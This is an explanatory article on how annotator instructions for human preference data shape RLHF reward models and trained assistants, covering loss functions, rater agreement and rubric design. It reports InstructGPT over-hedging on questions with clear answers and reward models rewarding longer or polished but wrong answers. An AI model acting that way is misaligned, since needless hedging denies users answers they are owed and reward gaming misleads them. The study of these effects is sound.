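# Annotator instructions for human preference data: writing rating rubrics and checking what models learn from them

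## How a rating instruction reaches a trained model

Annotator instructions are the documents that people follow when they judge a language model's responses. Companies that build chat assistants pay raters, also called annotators or labelers, to compare or score responses, and then train the assistant on these judgements, which are known as human preference data. The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The instructions set out which qualities count, what each point on a scale means and which quality takes priority when two conflict, so a single sentence in them can change how the trained model regularly responds.

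Developers need human preference data because pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For some tasks, developers can check an answer mechanically, such as by verifying a sum or running a program's tests. They can't check the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply this way, but people can still judge these qualities. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

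Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, built InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way, in three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts). The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model, which scores new responses, to predict the rankings (33,000 prompts). Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly. This last step used no human labels, so the instructions could influence the final model only through the demonstrations and the reward model.

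### From the rater's screen to a label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the ranking guidelines that NVIDIA gave its raters. Under the heading of correctness, for example, NVIDIA told raters to prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer.

Suppose the prompt is a question about who will win the next football World Cup. Response 1 names one country. Response 2 names a few favourites and adds that nobody can know. The rater first scores each response separately on several five-point scales (short ordered scales like these are called Likert scales) and then chooses one of seven options. Six of them run from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", coded −3 to 3 with no zero. The seventh is that neither response is valid. The rater may well find the confident answer more fun to read, but the rule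 covers this case, so she picks "Response 2 is better", coded 2.

NVIDIA combined several raters' votes into each label. Its vendor gave each task to three to five raters, and the researchers kept the three most similar votes, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, votes of 2, 2 and 1 average 1.67, which rounds to 2. The researchers dropped the 10% of tasks where the three closest votes were more than two points apart, and they also left out of training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to 0. InstructGPT had less protection against one rater's mistakes, because a single contractor labelled most comparisons to save money.

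*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each preference item in the training set as only a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. The item does not include the rule about uncertainty. NVIDIA's data also include the strength of each preference and a justification in the rater's own words, but the basic form of the training loss uses neither.

### Two ways to train a reward model

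A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a score instead of probabilities for the next word. Developers mostly train it on comparisons or scores.

Training on comparisons relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns the outcomes of paired contests into a score for each contestant. It links two scores to the probability that raters choose one response over the other:

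P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the untrained reward model scores the flat World Cup answer 1.2 and the uncertain one 0.7, but the raters preferred the uncertain one. The gap is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is 0.38, so the model gives the raters' choice a 38% chance. The loss is 0.97. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.38) = −0.62, so a gradient step of size 1 on the two scores raises the uncertain answer to 1.32 and lowers the flat one to 0.58. The probability of the raters' choice rises to 0.68 and the loss falls to 0.39. In real training, the step changes the network's weights, which changes the scores of similar responses as well as these two, so a judgement about football can affect answers about medicine.

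The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero and no fixed range. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 on one benchmark. Such scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt.

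A ranking fits the same scheme because K ranked responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these pairs into one large dataset made the reward model overfit, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They instead put all pairs from one prompt into a single training element and averaged the loss over them.

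Training on scores is a regression. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had raters score each response from 0 to 4 on five axes, an axis being one quality that raters score separately: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their reward model returns five numbers, and training minimises the squared distance between those numbers and the raters' scores. For one axis:

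loss = (predicted score − raters' score)²

If the raters gave the uncertain answer a 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the squared-error loss is 0.64. The slope is 2 × (2.2 − 3) = −1.6, so a step of size 0.25 raises the prediction to 2.6 and lowers the loss to 0.16. The flat answer has a separate target and loss, and training does not compare the two answers. Predicted scores are on the same scale that raters used (4 for a perfectly helpful response, 0 for one that does not help), so developers can compare them across prompts. Methods that include preference strength in the loss fall between this approach and training on pairwise comparisons.

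A rule about which response to prefer can directly affect a Bradley-Terry model, but it affects a regression model only if it changes the scores annotators give. This could happen if, for example, the description of a 4 for correctness mentions honesty about open questions.

### What the label leaves out

Two raters could choose Response 2 in the World Cup pair for different reasons. One dislikes false confidence and would have chosen it without any instructions. The other finds cautious answers tiresome but remembers the rule and follows it. Their choices produce the same records, the same losses and the same changes to the reward model, so the training data can't be used to separate what the raters valued from what the instructions told them to reward.

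More labels do not show whether raters were following a rule or their own preferences. If a share p of the labels for a pair goes to one response, the average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when that response's score exceeds the other's by log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a pool of raters would split evenly by taste, and the rule moves them to 90% for the uncertain answer. The best-fitting gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The gap is the same for a pool that never read the rule and chooses the uncertain answer 90% of the time from conviction. Regression has the same limit, because squared error is lowest at the mean score, whatever produced that mean.

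Rater carelessness also affects the same number. Liu and colleagues model a rater who attends to some items and chooses at random on the rest. If the rater chooses at random on one item in five, the 90% falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. A reward model fitted to that data cannot distinguish a firm rule that raters applied carelessly from a milder preference that they applied carefully. Lambert adds that the score also reflects tone, format and length, the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and the way the framing of the comparison influenced raters.

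Even perfect written justifications would not solve this problem, because raters write them with the same instructions in mind. Both of our raters would have written "Response 2 is honest about what nobody can know." In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained some models to write a justification before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs, while models of the same design trained only on the choice scored 90.0. The team warns that the dataset was small and the justifications were free-form.

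Testing the reward model on new raters who had the same instructions also doesn't show whether it learned from the instructions or from the raters' shared taste. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small drop is good evidence that the models had learned something the raters shared. But all five groups worked on one project with one set of instructions, so what they shared may have been taste, the instructions, or both.

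### From the reward model to the policy

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to this response, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The second part is a penalty on drifting away from that earlier model, which guards against responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Its weight β was 0.02. (In the version that became InstructGPT they added a further term that kept the policy good at predicting ordinary text.)

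Training can amplify a slight preference in the labels. The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores. With β at 0.02, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. Training may not reach that optimum, but it pushes the model toward it on every prompt.

Under NVIDIA's rule, raters should prefer responses that express uncertainty only when a question has no definite answer. The rater checks whether this condition holds, but the label does not record it. A reward model can learn the condition only from other items in which the question had a clear answer and the direct response was rated above the hedged one. If such items are rare, "hedging scores well" fits the labels about as well as "hedging scores well on open questions" and is the simpler pattern to learn.

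InstructGPT seems to have learned to over-hedge partly from an instruction given to its raters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the ball's size and velocity, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". Raters may then have favoured hedged outputs, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This explanation fits each step by which an instruction reaches a trained model, but it remains a suspicion. The team chose the example by hand, did not count how often the model over-hedged, and reports no second training run without the instruction. As a remedy, they proposed collecting data adversarially by looking for prompts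 on which the model fails, which would add comparisons where a direct answer is better than a hedged one.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the policy on the same preference pairs. These pairs still contain little information about the raters' reasons.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had trained their model towards the preferences of their raters and also towards "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions about edge cases. They said more study was needed of exactly how different instructions affect the data and, ultimately, the model's behaviour. In a lecture from 2026 or later, Lambert still describes the link from specification to data to behaviour as largely unaudited. Companies seldom publish the instructions agreed with their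 data vendors, so outsiders cannot compare them with the trained model.

### The parts of an instruction document

The published examples differ in length and style, but most of them contain the same parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the rater receives and has to do | Infer what the user wanted, then judge several outputs (Ouyang and colleagues) |
| Axes | Which qualities the rater scores separately | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity (Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*) |
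| Level descriptions | What a response must be like to earn a given score | Toxicity: 0 for none, 1 for slight or disputable, 2 for unambiguous (Ouyang and colleagues) |
| Priority order | Which quality wins when each response is better on a different one | Instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity (Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*) |
| Tie-breaks | What to do when nothing else separates the responses | Prefer the shorter one (Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*) |
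| Examples | How the rules apply to actual responses | A response pair with a written justification for each preference strength (Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*) |
| Skip rules | Which items should get no label | Skip samples that contain personal information (Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*) |

The rubric consists of the axes and their level descriptions. The rule about uncertainty is part of the priority order, where it helps define correctness, the second priority. So a response that expresses uncertainty but ignores half of the request should still lose to one that does what the user asked.

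Skip rules are easy to overlook because the labels don't show them. InstructGPT's raters skipped prompts whose task was very unclear and usually those they lacked the expertise to judge. For *HelpSteer2*, the researchers did some of this filtering in advance, removing non-English prompts and prompts containing code because their raters could not judge them. In both cases, the reward model gets no human judgements on such prompts and has to extrapolate from the others.

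The parts of a set of instructions also have to be consistent with each other, and sometimes they are not. OpenAI's instructions for judging toxicity asked raters to score how plausibly an output continues a given text, on a scale that described levels 1, 4 and 7, with 7 being an excellent continuation. A later passage on trade-offs treated outputs as plausible if they "would get a continuity score of 2", which is close to the worst score on that scale. The sentence may be left over from an earlier scale of 0 to 2, which the introduction mentions. A rater who took the sentence literally would apply the trade-off rule to the wrong outputs.

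### Measuring whether raters agree

Before training on the labels, developers can easily test whether the instructions worked as a common standard by giving the same items to several raters and checking how closely they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons on which two raters agree. For OpenAI's raters it was 72.6%, close to the 73% that researchers had reached among themselves in earlier work on summaries.

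Percentages have two weaknesses. Two people who toss coins between two options agree half of the time, so 50% can mean nothing at all. And on a scale from 0 to 4 a percentage treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 0 against a 4. Weighted kappa deals with both. In its most common form, with squared (quadratic) weights, it is

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (expected mean squared difference)

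The observed value compares the two raters' scores item by item. The expected value is what would result if each rater gave the same mix of scores but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and below 0 when they agree less than that.

Here two raters score ten responses:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
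|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the observed value is 4/10 = 0.4. Pairing each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten gives 100 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 360, so the expected value is 360/100 = 3.6. A quicker way to get 3.6 is to add the two raters' variances, 2.00 and 1.56, and the squared difference between their means, 0.04. Kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.6 = 0.89.

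The raters gave the same score to only 6 of the 10 responses, and unweighted kappa would be 0.50. Weighted kappa is much higher because all four disagreements are by a single point. If B had given the second response, one of those four, a 0 instead of a 3, there would still be 6 exact matches, but the observed value would rise to 1.9, the expected value would be 3.9, and weighted kappa would drop to 0.51. One large disagreement in ten lowers weighted kappa more than the four small ones together, which suits an ordered scale.

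This measure is a form of Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters at a time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance across a larger, fixed number of ratings per item, but its basic form treats the scores as unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and can weight disagreements to suit the type of scale. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues chose the quadratic form of Cohen's kappa because their scores are ordered, and preferred it to the other two measures because few of their about 1,000 raters had judged the same sets of items. The first reason is sound, but the second is a weak reason to reject alpha, which tolerates such gaps. Kappa values can also mislead when nearly all responses get the same score.

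All of these coefficients measure reliability, the degree to which raters agree, but not validity, which is whether they agree on the right thing. A clear rule raises reliability even if it is a bad rule. Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the pumpkin question, one saying that the pumpkin explodes and the other that it all depends, under an instruction to reward humility unconditionally. If all ten follow the instruction, they agree perfectly on the hedged answer, but the label is wrong for anyone who wanted to know what happens to the pumpkin.

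Low agreement is not always a fault of the instructions. Liu and colleagues stress that preference items typically have no true label, since people may legitimately want different things from an answer. A team can raise agreement by writing a rule that favors one of these preferences, but it should recognize that the rule is its own choice.

Evidence that ratings are valid has to come from people who don't share the rating instructions. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how well they matched the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. That selects people who read a task as its designers do, which helps reliability but doesn't test the designers' own judgement. The users who wrote the prompts could have tested it, but they took no part in the rating. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that what a user intended could differ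 from what a rater took the prompt to mean.

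## Deciding whether raters apply a written standard or their own preference

A team writing rating instructions first has to decide whether raters should apply a written standard or choose the response they prefer. The same rater can give opposite labels under the two instructions. The rater who chose the uncertain World Cup answer only because of NVIDIA's rule would have chosen the confident one if asked which she preferred, and she would have followed her instructions both times.

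Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the instructions set out one belief and raters apply it, so that a model trained on their labels will apply it too. A social media company needs this when it trains a filter to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own beliefs, as in a detailed survey, and a researcher can study who finds which posts hateful.

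Röttger and colleagues don't rank either approach above the other. They criticize datasets that fall between the two, where a team gives raters little guidance but still expects a single correct label. The resulting labels neither survey raters' opinions nor apply a consistent policy.

Disagreement between raters also means different things under the two approaches. If raters were applying a written standard, a split vote indicates that somebody misread the instructions or that the instructions were unclear, and the team can find and fix the problem. If they were giving their own preferences, a split vote may reflect a real difference of opinion or a slip of attention, and the labels don't show which. An agreement coefficient then measures at best how subjective the task is, not how well the raters worked.

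### An experiment with contested posts

Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of people to label the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from an older collection in which most posts had three raters. The team chose only posts on which those raters had split two to one, 100 with a majority for hateful and 100 with a majority against. They recruited 60 new raters in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to groups of ten men and ten women.

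| Group | Question | Further text | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | A request to ignore what other people might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A request to set personal feelings aside, and detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same as in the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.50% | 0.15 |

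The descriptive group's raters agreed 73.90% of the time, only six or seven percentage points more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and solving for chance agreement using the published figures gives about 67%. It is that high because the raters used one label far more often than the other. The prescriptive group's chance agreement was about 71%, and its observed agreement was more than 20 points higher.

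Raters in the control group were given a one-sentence definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or a group's members for belonging to it. They agreed with each other no more than the raters who had reported their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. If a team gives raters only a one-line definition, the labels probably reflect personal opinions, even if the team treats them as applications of a standard.

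The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the detailed guidelines. The control prompt printed in the paper's appendix lacks the sentence asking raters to set their feelings aside, which may explain part of the gap. The team also deliberately chose contested posts, so agreement without guidelines would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Giving a yes-or-no verdict on a 140-character post is also simpler than choosing between two long answers, which requires weighing several qualities. Still, the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 is very large, and one missing sentence seems unlikely to account for most of it.

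### What three teams told their raters

OpenAI and NVIDIA told their raters at some length what to value, but Anthropic mostly left that to its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers wanted to test training methods rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they let workers interpret the words "as they see fit".

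"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) reports that crowdworkers were mostly left to decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless. Honesty was a partial exception. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

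About 20 workers produced some 80% of Anthropic's data. Anthropic judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not select them by how they labelled. When its researchers later compared their own labels with the workers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects.

A team can also leave the instructions open and bring in a standard through hiring. For *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for testing training methods cheaply, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked workers a descriptive question, namely which of two outputs they preferred. But candidates first had to pass a 25-item test, and only the 16 of 34 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time were kept. Like OpenAI's screening of its contractors, such a test also removes careful people whose taste differs from the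 researchers'. Even after this selection, a single worker matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies chatbots that remember facts about their users, and its design is closer to a true survey. The researchers took queries from participants' own ChatGPT histories and generated two responses to each, one with access to the participant's stored memories and one without. Participants then chose the response they would prefer to receive. The instructions stressed overall preference and avoided suggesting that more personalisation is better.

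Participants did not favour the responses that used memory. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, they preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and judged the two about the same in the rest. When the model was instructed to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A rubric that treated personalisation as a virtue would have hidden this result, because raters who followed it would have rewarded behaviour they disliked. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the percentages do not describe all queries.

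### The case for a written standard

The most practical argument for a written standard is consistency. Dubois and colleagues trained two models on preferences from simulated raters, which were language models prompted to choose between outputs. One model learned from the choices of a single GPT-4 prompt, and the other from a pool of 13 different simulated raters, with a quarter of the choices flipped at random to imitate human variability. Before the flips, both sources matched human majority votes about 65% of the time. Human judges then compared the trained models with an older OpenAI model. The model trained on the single prompt's choices won 50% of comparisons. The model trained on the pool's choices won 43%, slightly below the 44% that the starting model had scored without preference training.

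Random flips are a cruder kind of inconsistency than genuine differences in taste, so this is indirect evidence for giving raters instructions. A model trained on real human choices did best, with 55%, even though those choices varied far more than GPT-4's, so consistent labels help only to the extent that users share the judgement behind them.

A written standard is also open to criticism. If the instructions define what counts as hateful, readers can see the definition, dispute it and ask for a change, which they can't do with the unspoken views of 20 workers. Errors are easier to correct too, because a team can compare a wrong label with the rule and then retrain the rater or rewrite the rule.

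Without a rule, raters may reward qualities nobody intended. The workers in *AlpacaFarm* tended to prefer longer outputs, and the reward model learned this preference. When the team generated 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but a tie-break in favour of the shorter response, like NVIDIA's, guards against rewarding length for its own sake.

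Röttger and colleagues note that whoever writes a standard needs to know both the subject and the data, and that raters need training and enough time to look things up. No standard covers every case, so raters still use their own judgement where it has no rule. Personal judgement can persist even where there is a rule. For example, targeted prompts have reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without removing it. Somebody also has to choose which belief the standard encodes, and may ignore the people it affects most.

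### The case for the rater's own judgement

Asking raters for their own judgment can reveal differences that a written standard would suppress. Studies that Röttger and colleagues review found that raters who are not Black are more likely to mark African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Another study compared eight countries and found wide differences over sexually explicit language but general agreement that support for mass murder is very harmful. A team can use these differences to see where its policy will be controversial.

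Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a different reason. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and they hoped that many varied judgements would be as useful as fewer, carefully checked ones. Some of their results support this. A reward model trained on the workers' choices scored 86% on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless responses, on which people had averaged 75%. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' did.

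The same test also exposed a weakness in the open approach. In the three cases where the model was most confidently wrong, it scored a thorough-sounding but misleading response above one that admitted ignorance. In one example, the better response declined to explain US presidential elections, and the worse one gave a polished account with wrong numbers. The researchers suggest that these human-written answers differed from the model-written ones in training. The model could also have learned to score polished answers highly because raters were not required to check facts.

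A more basic problem with descriptive data in preference training is that each pair gets far too few votes to capture a representative spread of views. Like a survey, descriptive data is informative only if the respondents represent some larger group. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One study they cite used 641 raters but covered only 15 posts.

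Standard training also discards the variation that the survey was meant to collect. Suppose 60% of users prefer a brisk answer and 40% a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two answers is then about 0.4, and with a penalty weight as small as InstructGPT's, the optimal policy would almost never give the gentle answer. A team that trains a single reward model on personal preferences has in effect adopted the majority's taste as its standard without writing it down.

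### Words that raters have to fill

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, object to how developers use words such as "aligned", "helpful" and "harmless". They take the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word with no fixed meaning that groups with different aims can all support, because each gives it its own meaning. Nearly everyone wants a harmless assistant, but when a team collects data, somebody has to decide whether, say, a frank answer about drug doses is harmful. If the instructions leave this open, whoever is rating the answer decides.

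Their framework separates two decisions that teams often confuse: whether to name specific qualities, and whether to define them.

| | One general question | Named qualities |
|---|---|---|
| With definitions | OpenAI's summarisation work asked for the best summary and described what makes a summary good | OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions using web searches, gave raters detailed instructions for judging helpfulness |
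| Without definitions | A public website asked visitors which of two chatbot answers was better | Anthropic's 2022 data named helpfulness and harmlessness but let workers interpret them |

Anthropic's instructions name qualities, but they give a rater little more help with a difficult case than a bare request for the better answer would. The control group in the hate speech experiment was in a similar position, since its members had a name and a sentence but no help with borderline posts.

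Kirk and colleagues argue that an open approach may hide power more effectively than a strict one, because it seems to let ordinary people decide even though a few US-based workers often decide for everyone. They point out that Anthropic's data made no provision for who the raters were, although the design relied on the raters' own interpretations. Anthropic could answer that it was comparing training methods, and that any reasonable reading of "helpful" was enough for that. But the published data was also used more widely. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, counted more than 240 models trained on it.

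The objection applies more to some qualities than to others. Kirk and colleagues treat the length of a response as obvious without a definition, and compare it to the horse in a 1745 Polish dictionary, whose entry says that everyone can see what a horse is. They also expect people to agree about extreme cases, such as an assistant that tries to harm somebody, and to disagree mainly at the margins. Providing a definition does not make the choice neutral either. Google based the safety instructions for its LaMDA chatbot on its own AI principles and still told raters to use common sense. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask teams to say which cell of the table they are in, without recommending a particular one.

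### Measuring how much the raters decide

Buyl and colleagues tried to put numbers on this latitude, which they call alignment discretion, by analogy with the discretion that judges have when laws conflict or do not cover a case. Their method takes a list of principles and asks, for each pair of responses, which response each principle favours. There are three possible outcomes:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
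- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

The World Cup pair would probably be a conflict. One of the researchers' principles is that an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid, which supports the uncertain answer. Another is that it should be obedient to the user, who asked for a winner, and only the confident answer names one. A rater has to choose between the two principles. When there is a consensus among the principles, the rater doesn't have to make that choice, and the researchers count picking the other answer as arbitrary.

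They then derived three measures:

- Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which a rater who had a preference chose against the consensus.
- Supremacy of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between the two in which the rater sided with the first. If caution and obedience conflict on 50 pairs and the rater sides with caution on 40, caution has a supremacy of 0.8. A logistic model like Bradley-Terry turns these shares into one priority weight per principle.
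- Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite order. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones, and two random rankings would average 0.5.

The team applied 21 principles from an earlier project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They used GPT-4o to label which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or none applied.

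| Who chose | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy from human raters, Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3 8B policy after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% |

In Anthropic's data, human raters chose against a consensus among the principles more than a quarter of the time. When principles conflicted, raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they favored no principle in every conflict. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in data about harm.

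"Arbitrary" is a strong word for these choices, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles and so could not have been disobeying them. GPT-4o's reading of a principle may also be wrong. Its own score is close to zero because its choices were compared with its own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 9.3% suggests that part of the human figure comes from disagreement with GPT-4o rather than carelessness. The researchers acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", takes discretion.

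In the PKU data, rules may have reduced raters' latitude. The raters judged safety using 19 harm categories and a rule that a response safe in all of them must rank above one that is not. Their safety choices went against a consensus of the 21 principles in 14.0% of cases, compared with 20.0% for their helpfulness choices, which had less detailed criteria. But many of the principles concern harm, so they would match safety labels better regardless of the rules.

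The reward model ranked the principles much as the raters had. Its discrepancy of 14.3% means that it put about 30 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles in the opposite order. The policy's ranking was further from the raters' than a random ranking would be, and RLHF had not brought it closer, since the same model's discrepancy was 69.0% before RLHF. The test may be unfair to the policy, because RLHF had trained it to write responses and the researchers asked it to judge them. Even so, the reward model had picked up the raters' priorities, but the policy's judgements did not reflect them.

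### Choosing question by question

A team can choose between a written standard and raters' own preferences separately for each question, by asking whether it would overrule an attentive rater whose answer differed from its own. If it would, it has a standard, and the instructions should state it. Otherwise, the question asks for an opinion, and a rule would only replace the rater's opinion with that of whoever wrote the instructions.

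| Question | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response contain false claims or dead links? | Prescribe, and require a check | Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with dead links |
| Should the response express uncertainty? | Prescribe, with the condition attached | Raters may apply an unconditional rule to questions that have a clear answer |
| Should the assistant refuse this request? | Prescribe | The developer has to answer for the policy and apply it consistently |
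| Which of two accurate, complete explanations is more pleasant to read? | Leave open | Readers legitimately differ |
| Is it welcome that the response uses stored facts about the user? | Leave open, and ask that user | Only the user can say |
| Which response is longer? | Don't ask | A program can count the words |

A team that wants raters to apply a written standard probably needs to give them more than a name and a one-line definition. If it wants raters' own preferences, the raters have to be the people whose preferences it wants to know, or a fair sample of them. If 20 contractors stand in for millions of users, the team learns only what those contractors like. The team should also screen these raters with attention checks rather than by agreement with its own answers, and keep every vote, because a majority label hides the differences between raters that the team wants to measure.

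When a team cannot reliably list the qualities that matter, Kirk and colleagues recommend asking raters a broad question, since the answers may reveal qualities nobody had thought of. The team can use the answers to draft a standard, but it should not later relabel them as applications of that standard.

The published dataset should state, for each question, whether raters applied a rule or gave their own view, who they were, how the team selected them and which version of the instructions they had. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) also proposes storing each label with the guideline that the rater relied on, because ordinary annotation doesn't preserve that connection. In the World Cup example, the record would include the preference of 2 and the rule about questions without a definite answer. A rater might still cite a rule to justify a choice she made by taste. But if a model later began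 to hedge about cannonballs and pumpkins, the team could find every label stored with the humility rule and have raters judge those pairs again.

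## Choosing between scores, comparisons and strength ratings

Once a team has decided what raters should judge, it has to choose the form of their answers. For the World Cup pair, a rater could score each response from 0 to 4, perhaps giving the confident one a 1 and the uncertain one a 3. She could instead pick the uncertain answer, with or without rating how much better it is. Some teams also let her call the two responses equal or reject both.

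A score rates each response separately against a fixed standard, so developers can set a threshold, such as keeping only responses that score a 4 as examples for fine-tuning. But on a five-point scale, two responses that differ slightly often get the same score. Raters also have to apply the standard consistently from the first item to the last.

Annotators can compare two responses without a fixed standard and can pick up small differences, but their choice doesn't record how good either response is. Preferring an excellent response to a good one produces the same label as preferring a poor response to a useless one. A strength rating adds the size of the gap, but "much better" can still describe a perfect answer beside a mediocre one or a mediocre answer beside a useless one.

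### Scores and choices from the same raters

NVIDIA's raters scored responses for helpfulness and also rated how strongly they preferred one response over another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. The scores differed by three or four points for 93.4% of strong preferences and by one point for 58.0% of slight preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The team took this as evidence that comparisons can distinguish between responses with the same score on a five-point scale.

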